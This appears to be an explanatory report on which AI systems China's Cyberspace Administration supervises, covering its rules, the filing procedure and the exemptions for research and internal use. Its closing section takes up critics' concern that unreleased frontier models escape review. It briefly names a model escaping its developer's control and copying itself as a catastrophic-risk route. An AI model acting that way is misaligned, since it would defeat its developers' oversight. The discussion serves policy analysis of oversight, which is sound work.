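# Which AI systems China's cyberspace regulator does and does not supervise

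## The regulator, its AI rules and the filing procedure

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's internet regulator and has led the drafting of most of its binding rules on artificial intelligence (AI). Within the Communist Party, the same office is called the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. The CAC's authority grew from its control of "internet information services", roughly the websites, apps and platforms that supply information to users. Its first two sets of AI rules both have that phrase in their titles.

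A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first put it through a procedure called filing (*bei'an*), in which officials examine the company's documents and test the service. A company that trains such a model but keeps it in the laboratory does not have to file. The difference comes partly from policy and partly from the kind of law the regulator can make.

### The ranks of Chinese law

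Statutes, which the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes, rank highest in ordinary Chinese legislation. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a practitioners' overview, lists the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law as the main statutes for AI. None of them is a law about AI, but a 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added an article that commits the state to supporting AI and supervising its risks. The article sets no detailed duties for companies.

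Regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet, come next, followed by departmental rules, which ministries and agencies issue. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, the main text governing chatbots and image generators, are a departmental rule. English-language commentary often blurs the distinction between the two levels. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, call the Interim Measures a "binding administrative regulation", but Chinese law reserves the term "administrative regulation" for regulations issued by the State Council.

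National standards fill in the technical detail. Those with the prefix GB are mandatory, such as GB 45438-2025 on how to label AI-generated content, while those with the prefix GB/T are only recommended. One of the recommended standards is GB/T 45654-2025, 国家市场监督管理总局's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. In it, the State Administration for Market Regulation and the national standards body set basic security requirements for generative AI services, covering training data, the model and the safeguards around it. An introductory note to the English translation, CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter provisions are, given how hard Chinese developers compete and how fast they release models. But Legal 500 notes that regulators widely use recommended standards to judge compliance. Companies that need the regulator's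 acceptance therefore have a much stronger practical reason to follow the standard than companies that don't.

Guidance has no legal force. The best-known example is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 issued in 2024 and updated in September 2025.

A departmental rule's rank limits what it can cover. Under China's Legislation Law, such a rule must stay within the issuing body's powers and carry out a statute or a State Council regulation, decision or order. Without that basis, it may not add to the duties of citizens or companies. Each text therefore begins by citing the higher laws behind it. Article 1 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cites the three statutes above and the Law on the Progress of Science and Technology. The newspaper reporters 张 and 蔡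 (2026) explain in *今起施行，拟人不替代人！创意海报带你读懂AI拟人化新规* that the 2026 rules on human-like AI are based on the same three statutes and on a State Council regulation protecting minors online.

The regulator's own mandate is the other constraint. In July 2026, the regulator (国家网信办) published *国家互联网信息办公室关于《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见的通知* (2026), which asked for comments on revised rules for internet information services. Under Article 4 of the draft, the regulator would coordinate cybersecurity work nationally and enforce the law on internet information content. The telecommunications authority would handle market access, market order and network resources. The police would handle cybercrime and public order online, the state security organs would handle threats to national security, and other departments would keep their own fields. The draft is not in force, but it shows how the government describes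 the division of work, in which the regulator's enforcement power covers content.

Penalties also depend on a rule's legal rank. A ministry can set only modest fines by rule, so heavy fines have to come from a statute. The April 2023 draft of the Interim Measures included fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for providers that refused to cooperate or committed serious violations. Sun and Zeng found that the final text removed these fines but kept suspension of the service as a penalty.

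### The five rules

| Rule | In force | Subject | Issued jointly with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisions on algorithmic recommendation | March 2022 | Algorithms that select, rank or personalise content | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology; Ministry of Public Security; State Administration for Market Regulation |
| Provisions on deep synthesis | January 2023 | Deepfakes and other synthetic text, images, audio and video | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology; Ministry of Public Security |
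| Interim Measures on generative AI | 15 August 2023 | Services that generate content for the public | National Development and Reform Commission; Ministries of Education, Science and Technology, Industry and Information Technology, and Public Security; National Radio and Television Administration |
| Measures on labelling | 1 September 2025 | Visible labels and hidden metadata on AI-generated content | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology; Ministry of Public Security; National Radio and Television Administration |
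| Interim Measures on human-like interaction | 15 July 2026 | Companions and other services that simulate a personality and offer sustained emotional interaction | National Development and Reform Commission; Ministry of Industry and Information Technology; Ministry of Public Security; State Administration for Market Regulation |

The industry ministry and the police co-signed all five rules. Joint issue is partly a legal necessity, since a matter within several ministries' powers needs either a joint rule or a State Council regulation. It can also change a rule's purpose. The regulator released the draft Interim Measures for comment on its own, but the final version had six co-issuers and new articles on promoting the industry. Sun and Zeng see a less prominent role for the regulator in this change. The 2026 rule has four co-issuers, listed in the law firm Latham & Watkins' account of the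 April 2026 text.

The rules have come to cover more subjects over time. A 2026 column in the Legal Daily (法治日报), *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展*, describes three stages. Statutes governed the data and networks that AI relies on, the rules of 2022 to 2025 governed content, and the 2026 rule governs the relationship between a person and a machine. The column argues that a companion app can pass every check on single messages and still manipulate its user over months. Like the Interim Measures, the 2026 rule still covers only services to the public in mainland China.

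### How filing works

According to Carnegie Endowment (2024), the first two rules in the table created and then amended the public registry of algorithms. Filing started as a notification. Article 24 of the 2022 rule gave providers ten working days after launch to enter their details in an online system. This duty applied only to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" (the public-opinion threshold). Article 17 of the Interim Measures kept the same threshold and filing system, and it too required a security assessment, which consists of tests and documents intended to show that the service is safe to offer.

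Generative AI thus brought little change to the written rules, but practice changed a good deal. *sb 1047 with socialist characteristics*, by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers from April to June 2024 and describes two parallel filings. The older algorithm filing is largely a formality. The newer one, which lawyers call the large-model filing, applies to public-facing generative AI products and involves repeated testing of the model by or for the authorities.

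*广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, an official guide from Guangzhou's industry bureau (广州市工业和信息化局), sets out both filing procedures. For the algorithm filing, a company first has its identity approved in the online system and then enters the algorithm. It uploads a letter of commitment, a statement of how it meets its responsibility for algorithm security, a self-assessment report, and a text for publication that explains the algorithm's basic principle, operation, uses and purpose.

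The large-model filing goes through two levels of government:

1. The provider reports to the cyberspace office of its province and receives a filing form.
2. It assesses its own service and prepares the documents: the form, a security assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules its staff follow in annotating training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
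3. It hands these to the provincial office with details of its programming interface (API) and two kinds of test account, one with the provider's extra content moderation switched on and one without.
4. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the service. If the service falls short, the provider revises its documents or adjusts the model and submits again.
5. The national office reviews the documents a second time and carries out its own technical review. A provider that passes receives a filing number, and one that fails has to start again.

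The two kinds of account presumably let officials see how the model behaves with and without its filters. Bit Wise's sources disagreed about who does the testing. Some said that provincial offices ran tests themselves, others that they only forwarded papers to Beijing, and several lawyers believed that outside agencies did the work. Procedures were changing from month to month at the time of the interviews, so the Guangzhou sequence is a better guide to the official design than to every applicant's experience.

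*China's AI Landscape*, Qian's study of more than 6,000 registry records up to November 2025, puts the usual wait at two to five months for a model that a company has trained or fine-tuned itself, and two to three months for a service that uses someone else's model unchanged.

Bit Wise compares two scholars' views on whether this procedure amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang reports lawyers' observations that many firms merely register their security assessments with local offices and need no licence. Matt Sheehan argues that officials turned filing into something like a licence by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Sheehan's description fits the large-model filing better, because the Guangzhou guide makes the filing number conditional on two rounds of review. No one formally fails, one of the lawyers told Bit Wise, but a provider may spend a long time adjusting and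 resubmitting. Not filing has also become riskier. Legal 500 reports a national enforcement campaign from April 2026 whose targets included services that had not filed.

### Registration, and what the public can see

Registration (*dengji*) is the lighter procedure, for an application that directly calls a model someone else has already filed, usually through an API, and that itself meets the public-opinion threshold. A typical case would be a shopping app that adds an assistant running on a filed model. The provider needs no security assessment report and receives an "online number" instead of a filing number. The Guangzhou guide describes one chain of approval up to Beijing for both procedures, but the regulator's own notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), assigns registration to the local offices.

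That notice, dated 20 November 2026, also has the latest totals. By 31 October, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and 955 applications or functions had completed registration. At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Registrations more than doubled in ten months while filings grew by two-thirds, so a rising share of the listed services went through the lighter check. DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot were both on the list in spring 2025, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). An application already on the market must display the name of the model it uses and the filing or online number.

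The lists contain little information about the technology. They include only successful filings, so no one outside the government knows how many applicants gave up. They also record model families and rarely identify versions. Qian points out that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry even though they are very different systems. The notice for September and October 2026 lists a change to only one existing filing. The totals are also an unreliable measure of activity, because dozens of cities pay companies between 500,000 and 5 million yuan for each filing.

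张 and 蔡 report that the provider of a human-like service must also send an assessment report to the provincial office once it has a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, among other triggers. The rule also provides for algorithm filing, according to 郭's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026).

### Services and models

This procedure starts from a service, but much of the current argument about AI safety is about models, often frontier or open-weight ones. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. China has several developers close to that level. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) cites independent assessments that put the leading Chinese systems about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American models in mid-2026, and names Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba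 alongside DeepSeek. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters other people can download and run on their own machines.

A developer can train a frontier model, use it internally for months, or publish its weights without obviously launching a service to the public. According to Qian, the registry does not cover companies' internal systems, non-public research (including military work) or overseas operations, among other things. This leaves open which AI systems never go through the filing procedure and whether that matters.

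## What the rules cover and what they exempt, clause by clause

Three articles of the Interim Measures decide most questions about which generative AI systems the regulator supervises. Article 2 sets the scope, Article 17 specifies which services need a security assessment and filing, and Article 20 covers services from abroad. The regulator's other rules define their scope differently, so a system outside the Interim Measures may still fall under one of them.

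### The four conditions in Article 2

The Interim Measures, which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued with six other agencies, apply to services that use generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. They do not cover a system that does not generate content, is not provided as a service, is not offered to the public, or does not serve people in mainland China.

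Article 22 defines generative AI technology as models and related technology that can generate text, images, audio, video and other content. A bank's model for scoring loan applicants produces a number, and a camera system that reads number plates identifies characters already in the image. Neither obviously generates content in this sense, however much harm its errors might do. The text does not settle what "other content" includes.

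The Interim Measures define a provider broadly, to include individuals as well as organisations, and those who offer generation through an API. The definition does not depend on size or on charging a fee, so a free app by a single developer can qualify. Training a model is not in itself a service, and the Measures regulate training only for models that end up in one. Once a company becomes a provider, some of its duties apply to that earlier work. Article 7 requires lawful sources for training data and foundation models, and Article 8 requires clear rules and quality checks for data annotation. Under Article 19, inspectors can ask a provider to explain where its training data came from, how much there was and how staff labelled it.

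The rules do not define "public". Sun and Zeng asked whether the April 2023 draft would cover a service licensed to one private company for internal use. They think the final text only partly answers this, and the treatment of services sold to businesses is still in dispute.

"Mainland China" translates *jingnei*, literally "within the borders", which in Chinese law usually means the mainland without Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. The condition depends on where the users are, so a foreign company serving people in Shanghai meets it, but a Shanghai company serving only people in Jakarta does not.

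### The exemption for research and internal use

The last paragraph of Article 2 exempts companies, trade associations, institutions for teaching or research, public cultural bodies and professional organisations when they study, develop or apply generative AI. The exemption applies only if they provide no generative AI service to the domestic public. The list in the Chinese text ends with *deng* ("and so on"), so other bodies can qualify too. Some English translations omit this word.

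Read strictly, this paragraph exempts nothing that the Interim Measures would otherwise cover. The scope sentence already covers only services to the public, and it covers a company that provides them whether or not the company's type appears on the list. The paragraph did give companies certainty. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released*, a client note from the law firm Han Kun, write that developers have far less compliance work while they are building a model, and that companies that want their staff to use generative AI need to worry less about breaking the rules.

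It is not entirely clear from the wording whether the condition applies to the activity or to the organisation. If it applied to the organisation, a company with one public chatbot would lose the exemption for all its internal research. The distinction makes little practical difference, since an unreleased model is not a service to the public on either reading. Baidu, for example, would have to comply for Ernie Bot but not for an experiment that only its engineers can use.

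The exemption applies regardless of how capable the model is, how much computing power went into it or how long the developer uses it internally.

Sun and Zeng instead read the paragraph as excluding the listed bodies from "the public". This would matter a great deal to suppliers, because selling to a hospital or a factory would then not count as selling to the public. They cite an expert opinion on the regulator's official WeChat account that endorsed both internal use and what it called the vertical supply of the technology among such bodies. An opinion published there probably reflects official thinking, but it is not law, and the exemption's wording concerns what these bodies do with the technology, not what others sell to them.

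The list of exempt organizations does not include government offices, but a ministry that drafts its paperwork with a language model is still outside the rules because it is not offering a service to the public. The regulator has dealt with this kind of use through guidance, which CSET translated as *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*. The guidance encourages central and local offices to use AI for paperwork, surveillance and forecasting, but discourages hasty adoption and urges lower levels of government to share the systems of the levels above them. The rules would cover a chatbot that a city opened to its residents, since Article 2 has no exception for services that the state provides.

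### How the scope shrank in 2023

The scope clause in the regulator's draft of 11 April 2023 included research and development, alongside the use of generative AI products and service to the domestic public. A laboratory could read the clause as covering development only where a public service followed, but could not be sure that this reading was correct. The final text, dated 10 July, moved research and development from the scope clause to the exemption.

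Other changes also loosened the draft's requirements. The draft would have required providers to "ensure" the accuracy and diversity of their training data, while the final text requires them to take effective measures to improve both. The final text also omits a duty to verify users' real identities, which Duan and colleagues think may have been unworkable for services offered through an API.

Duan and colleagues write that the exclusion of research and internal use reflects comments from the public consultation. Sun and Zeng cautiously suggest that feedback from Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime, YITU, Megvii and CloudWalk influenced the change in scope, along with feedback from legal experts and from research institutes affiliated with authorities such as the industry ministry. Neither account quotes an official explanation for the change.

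Industry pressure is the better documented cause, but the ministries that joined as co-issuers may also have contributed to the change. Three of them, responsible for science, industry and economic planning, are tasked with promoting AI, and the final text added the Law on the Progress of Science and Technology as a legal basis. But the regulator had given its internal approval on 23 May, only 13 days after the consultation closed, and Sun and Zeng offer no direct evidence of what each ministry wanted.

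### News, publishing, film and the arts

After the scope sentence, Article 2 gives precedence to any other state provisions on using generative AI services for news and publishing, film and television production, or literary and artistic creation. A film studio that generates scenes with AI must therefore first check the rules of the film and broadcasting authorities. If those rules do not cover the point, the Interim Measures still apply to the service.

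This paragraph of the Interim Measures gives precedence to more kinds of legal text than the equivalent clauses in the regulator's two earlier AI rules. Those clauses give precedence only to "laws and administrative regulations", which rank above the regulator's rules. The Interim Measures give precedence to anything the state has otherwise provided, which seems to include another ministry's departmental rule.

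Other clauses add requirements without replacing any. Article 23 requires providers to obtain any licences needed under other laws. Duan and colleagues noted in 2023 that generative AI needed no licence of its own, but that a provider might need one for telecommunications, online audiovisual programmes or internet culture. Similarly, Article 31 of the 2026 rule on human-like interaction requires a companion service that touches on health or finance to also follow the rules of those fields.

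### The public-opinion threshold in Article 17

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing only for services above the public-opinion threshold. Services below it must still follow the Measures' other rules, which require them to keep out illegal content, protect users' data, label images and video, and handle complaints.

The draft would have required a security assessment before a provider used any generative AI product to serve the public. Sun and Zeng describe the final version as a targeted approach that avoids a blanket requirement.

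The Interim Measures do not define the threshold. For the assessment, Article 17 refers to existing national regulations, chiefly provisions that the regulator and the police issued in 2018. Those provisions list forums, blogs, chat groups, public accounts, short video and livestreaming, plus any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or can mobilise people to do particular things. They were written with social media in mind, where one user's words reach many others. A chatbot fits that description only loosely because it answers one person at a time, although it can give the same slanted answer to millions of people separately.

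According to Bit Wise, the large-model filing applies to public-facing products in general, so in practice the filter excludes less than its wording suggests. Sun and Zeng report that eleven companies had filed and received approval by 4 September 2023, within three weeks of the Interim Measures taking effect, and suggest that some may have filed voluntarily to reduce future risk. A provider unsure whether it must file has good reason to do the same. Narrow tools, such as an app that removes the background from a photograph, are the most likely to fall below the threshold, but the text does not name any.

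### Services from abroad

Article 20 lets the regulator notify other agencies to take "technical measures and other necessary measures" when a service from outside mainland China reaches the public there and breaks Chinese rules. Duan and colleagues understand this mainly as a power to block websites and apps. A foreign company with no staff or assets in China is hard to fine, so the remedy is to restrict access to its service instead.

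Sun and Zeng interpret Article 2 as covering any service accessible to the mainland public, wherever the provider is. They connect the article with the ways people were getting around access limits. OpenAI did not accept registrations from China, but soon after ChatGPT's release, logins for it were on sale on the shopping site Taobao. Their interpretation goes somewhat further than the text, which requires someone to "provide" the service. If a company refuses Chinese customers but people in China use its service through resold accounts or private networks, it is not obvious that the company is providing the service to them.

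Domestic companies that build on foreign models cannot make this argument. According to Duan and colleagues, a Chinese firm that embeds a foreign service in a product for the domestic public must comply with the Interim Measures and can face penalties under Article 21. App stores acted against such products before the Interim Measures took effect. The lawyers Xie Shipo and Zhao Pan, also of Han Kun, reported in August 2023 that a leading app store had announced the removal on 31 July of nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT services. The store told the developers that they lacked the permits to operate in China and referred them to the rule on deep synthesis.

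### The rules on recommendation, deep synthesis and labelling

The store could rely on that rule because its scope does not depend on the Interim Measures. The five scope clauses compare as follows.

| Rule | What it covers | Must the service reach "the public"? | Notable extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms (2022) | Internet information services that use recommendation algorithms, including generative ones | No | Dispatch algorithms, such as those that assign work to couriers |
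| Deep synthesis (2023) | Internet information services that use deep synthesis | No | Companies that supply the technology to a provider |
| Generative AI (2023) | Services that generate content | Yes | Provision through an API |
| Labelling (2025) | Providers that fall under any of the three rules above | Only where the generative AI rule is the sole link | App stores and platforms that carry the content |
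| Human-like interaction (2026) | Services that simulate a personality in continuous emotional interaction | Yes | A security assessment at launch |

Article 2 of the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (DigiChina, 2022) covers five types of algorithm that provide information to users. The first is "generative or synthetic" algorithms, so the regulator had a claim to supervise generative services more than a year before the Interim Measures.

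The deep synthesis rule covers more companies. AGORA's English translation, *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), has a separate category of "technical supporters", who supply the technology behind someone else's service. They share the provider's duties on training data and must review their algorithms regularly. If they offer tools for generating or editing faces or voices, they must carry out a security assessment or have a professional body do so, and the clause does not include the public-opinion threshold. The official Chinese text limits the rule to China, but AGORA's translation omits this limit.

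Neither of these older rules has an exemption for research or internal use, and the exemption in the Interim Measures applies only to "these Measures". Sun and Zeng conclude that the older rules cover any service using generative AI, whether individuals, enterprises or the public use it. But both rules apply to "internet information services", which a State Council regulation of 2000 defines as providing information to internet users over the internet. A paid service that a company's customers reach online fits that definition. A model that a bank runs on its own network for its staff probably does not, and neither does a model that a laboratory is still training. The older rules therefore narrow the gap in supervision much more for services sold to businesses than for unreleased models.

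The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) apply to providers that fall under the recommendation, deep synthesis or generative AI rule. A company outside the generative AI rule (the Interim Measures) may still have to label its output because the deep synthesis rule covers it. The four issuing bodies published the labelling measures by notice, although departmental rules are usually issued by numbered order. Article 13 leaves penalties to other laws and rules.

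### Human-like interaction

The regulator's draft rule on human-like AI, dated 27 December 2025, covered products and services that simulate human personality traits, ways of thinking and styles of communication, and that interact emotionally with people. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, pointed out that this described nearly every chatbot, since most imitate human conversation and most can respond emotionally if a user wants them to. The draft also set extra duties for "emotional companionship services", which implied that the rule as a whole covered more than companions.

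Singer and Sheehan doubted that the regulator wanted such a wide rule. The draft required each user's separate consent before a company could train on that user's conversations, and almost all Chinese developers train on such data. Applying this requirement to every chatbot would have hurt the industry's competitiveness. They describe a proposal by Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar on the standards committee TC260, to regulate a type of behaviour instead of a type of product. Hong's test has three criteria: the system actively recognises the user's emotions, the results affect its output, and it responds in a structured empathetic style. A dialogue that met two of them would count as emotional interaction.

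The final text of April 2026 covers only services that involve *continuous* emotional interaction, and it exempts customer service, knowledge questions, work assistants, education and scientific research. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), from the consultancy Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, describes the narrower scope as one of several changes that made compliance easier for industry, while the protection of children became stricter. The final text keeps the consent requirement only for sensitive personal information.

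Article 2 of the final rule exempts the named uses only if they involve no continuous emotional interaction, so a tutoring app that a pupil comes to confide in regularly would be covered. The rule does not specify how many conversations, or over how many weeks, make an interaction continuous. In a 2026 article in Sun Yat-sen University's journal, the legal scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin still criticize the definitions of the core concepts and call for the rule to distinguish direct providers from indirect ones.

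For services within its scope, the rule is stricter than Article 17. A provider must carry out a security assessment and report to the provincial office when it launches a service, whether or not the service could influence public opinion.

Lawyers disagree about whether the rule covers foreign companion apps. In *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), Latham & Watkins notes that the rule, unlike the Interim Measures, does not mention foreign providers, and says it is unlikely to extend to them. Jia Weiheng and Long Jiwei of Han Kun had read the draft's phrase about serving the public in mainland China as broad enough to include services from abroad, and the final text kept that phrase. Latham & Watkins also says the rule probably does not cover internal use and research because they do not serve the public, which matches the usual view of the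 Interim Measures.

The regulator may also issue a rule on digital virtual humans. It asked for comments on a draft in spring 2026, which Han Kun described as filling the gap between chat services and physical robots.

### The 2026 document on AI agents

An AI agent is a system that answers questions and also carries out tasks, such as booking a trip or changing files on a computer. On 8 May 2026 the regulator, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued a policy on agents, the Implementation Opinions on the Standardised Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) translates it in full. The policy defines agents as systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution, and lists 19 areas of use, including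 manufacturing, power grids, courts and hospitals.

The Opinions do not bind companies. They contain no penalties or date of entry into force, and most of their 38 items are instructions for officials to study, explore or encourage something. Their stated basis is the State Council's "AI+" policy of August 2025, a plan for spreading AI through the economy, rather than the statutes behind the regulator's binding rules. In Sinocism's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), the regulator describes them as a concrete measure for carrying out that policy. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) and Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026) both call them "guidelines". The consultancy Trivium China calls them "high-level opinions" in *CAC, NDRC,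 and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026).

The Opinions are still the best indication of how the regulator might treat agents later. Item 6 would divide decisions into those only the user may take, those that need the user's authorisation and those the agent may take alone. Item 11 would sort agents by setting and potential impact. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the regulator and the sector's own authority would decide which uses to permit and could require filing, testing and product recalls. For everyday entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely on companies' self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

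This scheme does not depend on whether an agent serves the public. An agent that dispatches electricity inside a grid company would be in the stricter group, although it is an internal tool under the Interim Measures. If the three bodies turned item 11 into a binding rule, that rule would cover systems that Article 2 now leaves out. Until then, the existing rules apply to agents as they do to any other service. A consumer agent that writes messages is covered because it generates content for the public. It is doubtful whether moving money or deleting files also counts as "content", and such actions are what most distinguish agents from chatbots.

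### Five systems classified

Applied to five simple cases, the Interim Measures give these results.

| System | Covered? | Deciding clause | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A university's research model | No | Article 2, exemption for education and research institutions | Opening it to the public, for example through a website |
| A bank's assistant for its own staff | No | Article 2, exemption for enterprises that apply the technology | Putting the assistant in the app that customers use |
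| A public chatbot | Yes | Article 2, scope sentence; Article 17 for filing | Withdrawing it from the mainland public |
| A Chinese company's service sold only abroad | No | Article 2, "within the territory" | Accepting users in mainland China |
| A military model | No | Article 2, no service to the public | Offering a version to the public |

The university has the clearest exemption, but its position becomes uncertain when it opens a system to more users. A campus assistant for 40,000 students might count as internal use, because the university knows and admits every user, or as a service to a large section of the public. An invitation-only trial could also be classified either way. The text sets no number of users above which a group becomes the public, and no test based on how people join. It also does not specify whether publishing a model's weights, with no service attached, counts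 as providing anything to the public.

The exemption applies only to the bank. Whether the company that supplied the assistant is also exempt depends on whether selling to a business counts as serving the public. The exemption also removes only the duties in the Interim Measures, so the bank still has to follow the data protection statutes and its financial supervisor's rules.

Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* read the 2025 draft on human-like AI as excluding products aimed at overseas users, and the same reasoning fits the Interim Measures. If mainland users gain access to a service sold abroad, the Measures may still apply, depending on whether "provide" means aiming a service at people or merely leaving it within their reach. Article 20 would not settle this, because it deals with services that originate outside the mainland.

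Article 2 covers only services offered to the public, so it does not cover the military model, which only soldiers use. The article does not name the armed forces, but the regulator would have little authority over that model anyway, since Chinese law lets the Central Military Commission make its own rules for the armed forces. A defence contractor has no such separate status, so Article 2 would apply to any chatbot it sold to the public.

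## The view that the exemptions leave the most capable models unsupervised

Under Article 2 of the Interim Measures, a frontier developer's unreleased model has the same status as a university's research project or a bank's assistant for its own staff. None of them needs a security assessment. Critics argue that this leaves out the systems most likely to cause a catastrophe, and that the assessment looks for the wrong dangers in the models it does cover. Their case has four steps:

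1. Dangerous capabilities appear while a developer is training a model and using it internally.
2. The duty to have the model assessed begins only when the developer launches a service to the public.
3. The duty depends on the service's influence on public opinion, not on the model's capability or the computing power behind it.
4. The assessment mostly tests the content of the model's answers.

Different authors argue for different parts of this view. Kwon and Casper (2026) argue the part about internal use in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, though they write about American and European law. Hogue-Spears sums up the legal point in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*, writing that the Interim Measures "regulate the service, not the model", but he does not think this leaves Beijing powerless.

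Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) criticize the assessment in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, writing that China's measures "primarily target content-level and security-related harms rather than catastrophic risk prevention". Most of the six researchers work at Chinese universities. They use "catastrophic" to mean at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. The two main routes they consider are a model helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction and a model escaping its developer's control and copying itself. Kodama is blunter in a personal post, *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), complaining that leading Chinese companies neither test new models for dangerous capabilities nor publish safety policies, and that nothing obliges them to.

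### Danger before launch

Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Companies often use "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request, because refusals hinder research. They may also let these models read proprietary code, change experimental code and start training runs, which a public chatbot normally cannot do. A developer can also use its best model to help design the next one, so decisions that no outsider sees affect what the public later receives. The examples come from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose chief executives have talked openly about such uses.

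Part of this view is hard to dispute, since a model already has most of its abilities when training ends, before the public can use it. Whether it can do serious harm before launch depends on the type of danger. A stranger who wants help with a pathogen cannot get it from a model that only the developer's staff can use, so an assessment just before launch comes at about the right time. The same assessment comes too late if a model escapes control during development, an employee misuses a version that was not trained to refuse harmful requests, or a thief copies the weights.

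It is less clear whether Chinese developers have models this dangerous yet. Hogue-Spears wrote in July 2026 that no Chinese company had released a model in the class of Anthropic's Mythos 5, whose hacking ability the US government treated as a national security matter. Kodama estimated in 2025 that the leading American companies were at most a year ahead of the leading Chinese ones. If that still holds, Chinese developers would match Mythos 5, launched in June 2026, by about June 2027. They would presumably use such models internally before releasing them.

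### A duty that begins at public launch

The claim about timing depends on the legal text, which is clear for a model that only its developer uses. Kwon and Casper criticise several Western laws for leaving the status of internal systems ambiguous. The Interim Measures are less ambiguous because they exempt internal use outright.

The filing procedure can lengthen the period of internal use. A developer must finish a model before submitting it, as Qian notes, and can use it internally during the months of review. Established developers often avoid the wait by releasing a new version under an existing registry entry, but the new version may then get no further outside review. The national standard on generative AI security calls for a new assessment after important updates but lets the provider do this assessment itself.

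Perversely, the rule also requires no filing from a developer that withholds a model because it thinks the model is too dangerous for the public. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to approved American organisations in mid-2026. A Chinese company that kept a similar model to itself would not need a security assessment under the Interim Measures. If it supplied the model to a few chosen customers, the requirement would depend on whether selling to businesses counts as serving the public.

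Kwon and Casper contrast AI with nuclear power, where American plants have government inspectors on site, and with drug development, where companies submit trial plans before testing a medicine on people. The comparison supports earlier oversight only if internal use is itself dangerous. A reactor can harm people nearby, and a drug trial exposes volunteers to risk from its first day, but a model in a laboratory harms outsiders only if something goes wrong or someone misuses it.

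Regulators also have few other ways to learn about an unreleased model. A public product generates user complaints, press reports and independent tests, but an internal one may generate none of these. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* summarises an interview with the legal scholar Zhang Linghan, a listed drafter of the national standard. She explains that Chinese frontier regulation does not require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and depends mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and "timely reporting to the government". Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 paper on talks between the United States and China, finds that Beijing "still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator".

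Voluntary promises fill only part of this gap. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, pledged in December 2024 to assess their models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. Three Chinese companies had already promised at the Seoul AI summit that May to publish safety frameworks. Zhang and colleagues found that none of the three had done so, but also that eight of the twenty signatories worldwide had not. Some developers do more than the law requires. AI Safety in China reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had curbed its Kimi model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

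### A trigger that does not measure capability

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a paper on certifying AI systems, says that China classifies a system's risk mainly by its capacity to shape political discourse. Article 17 supports this, since it has no threshold for capability or computing power.

The choice of trigger has little effect on whether the developer of a publicly available frontier model must file, because public chatbots generally go through the large-model filing anyway. It could matter more for specialised tools. A public service that finds software flaws or designs proteins might be dangerous but have almost no influence on public opinion, so it could fall below the threshold. The trigger also does not single out the strongest models for closer study, and the national standard sets the same pass marks for a small company's chatbot and a frontier model.

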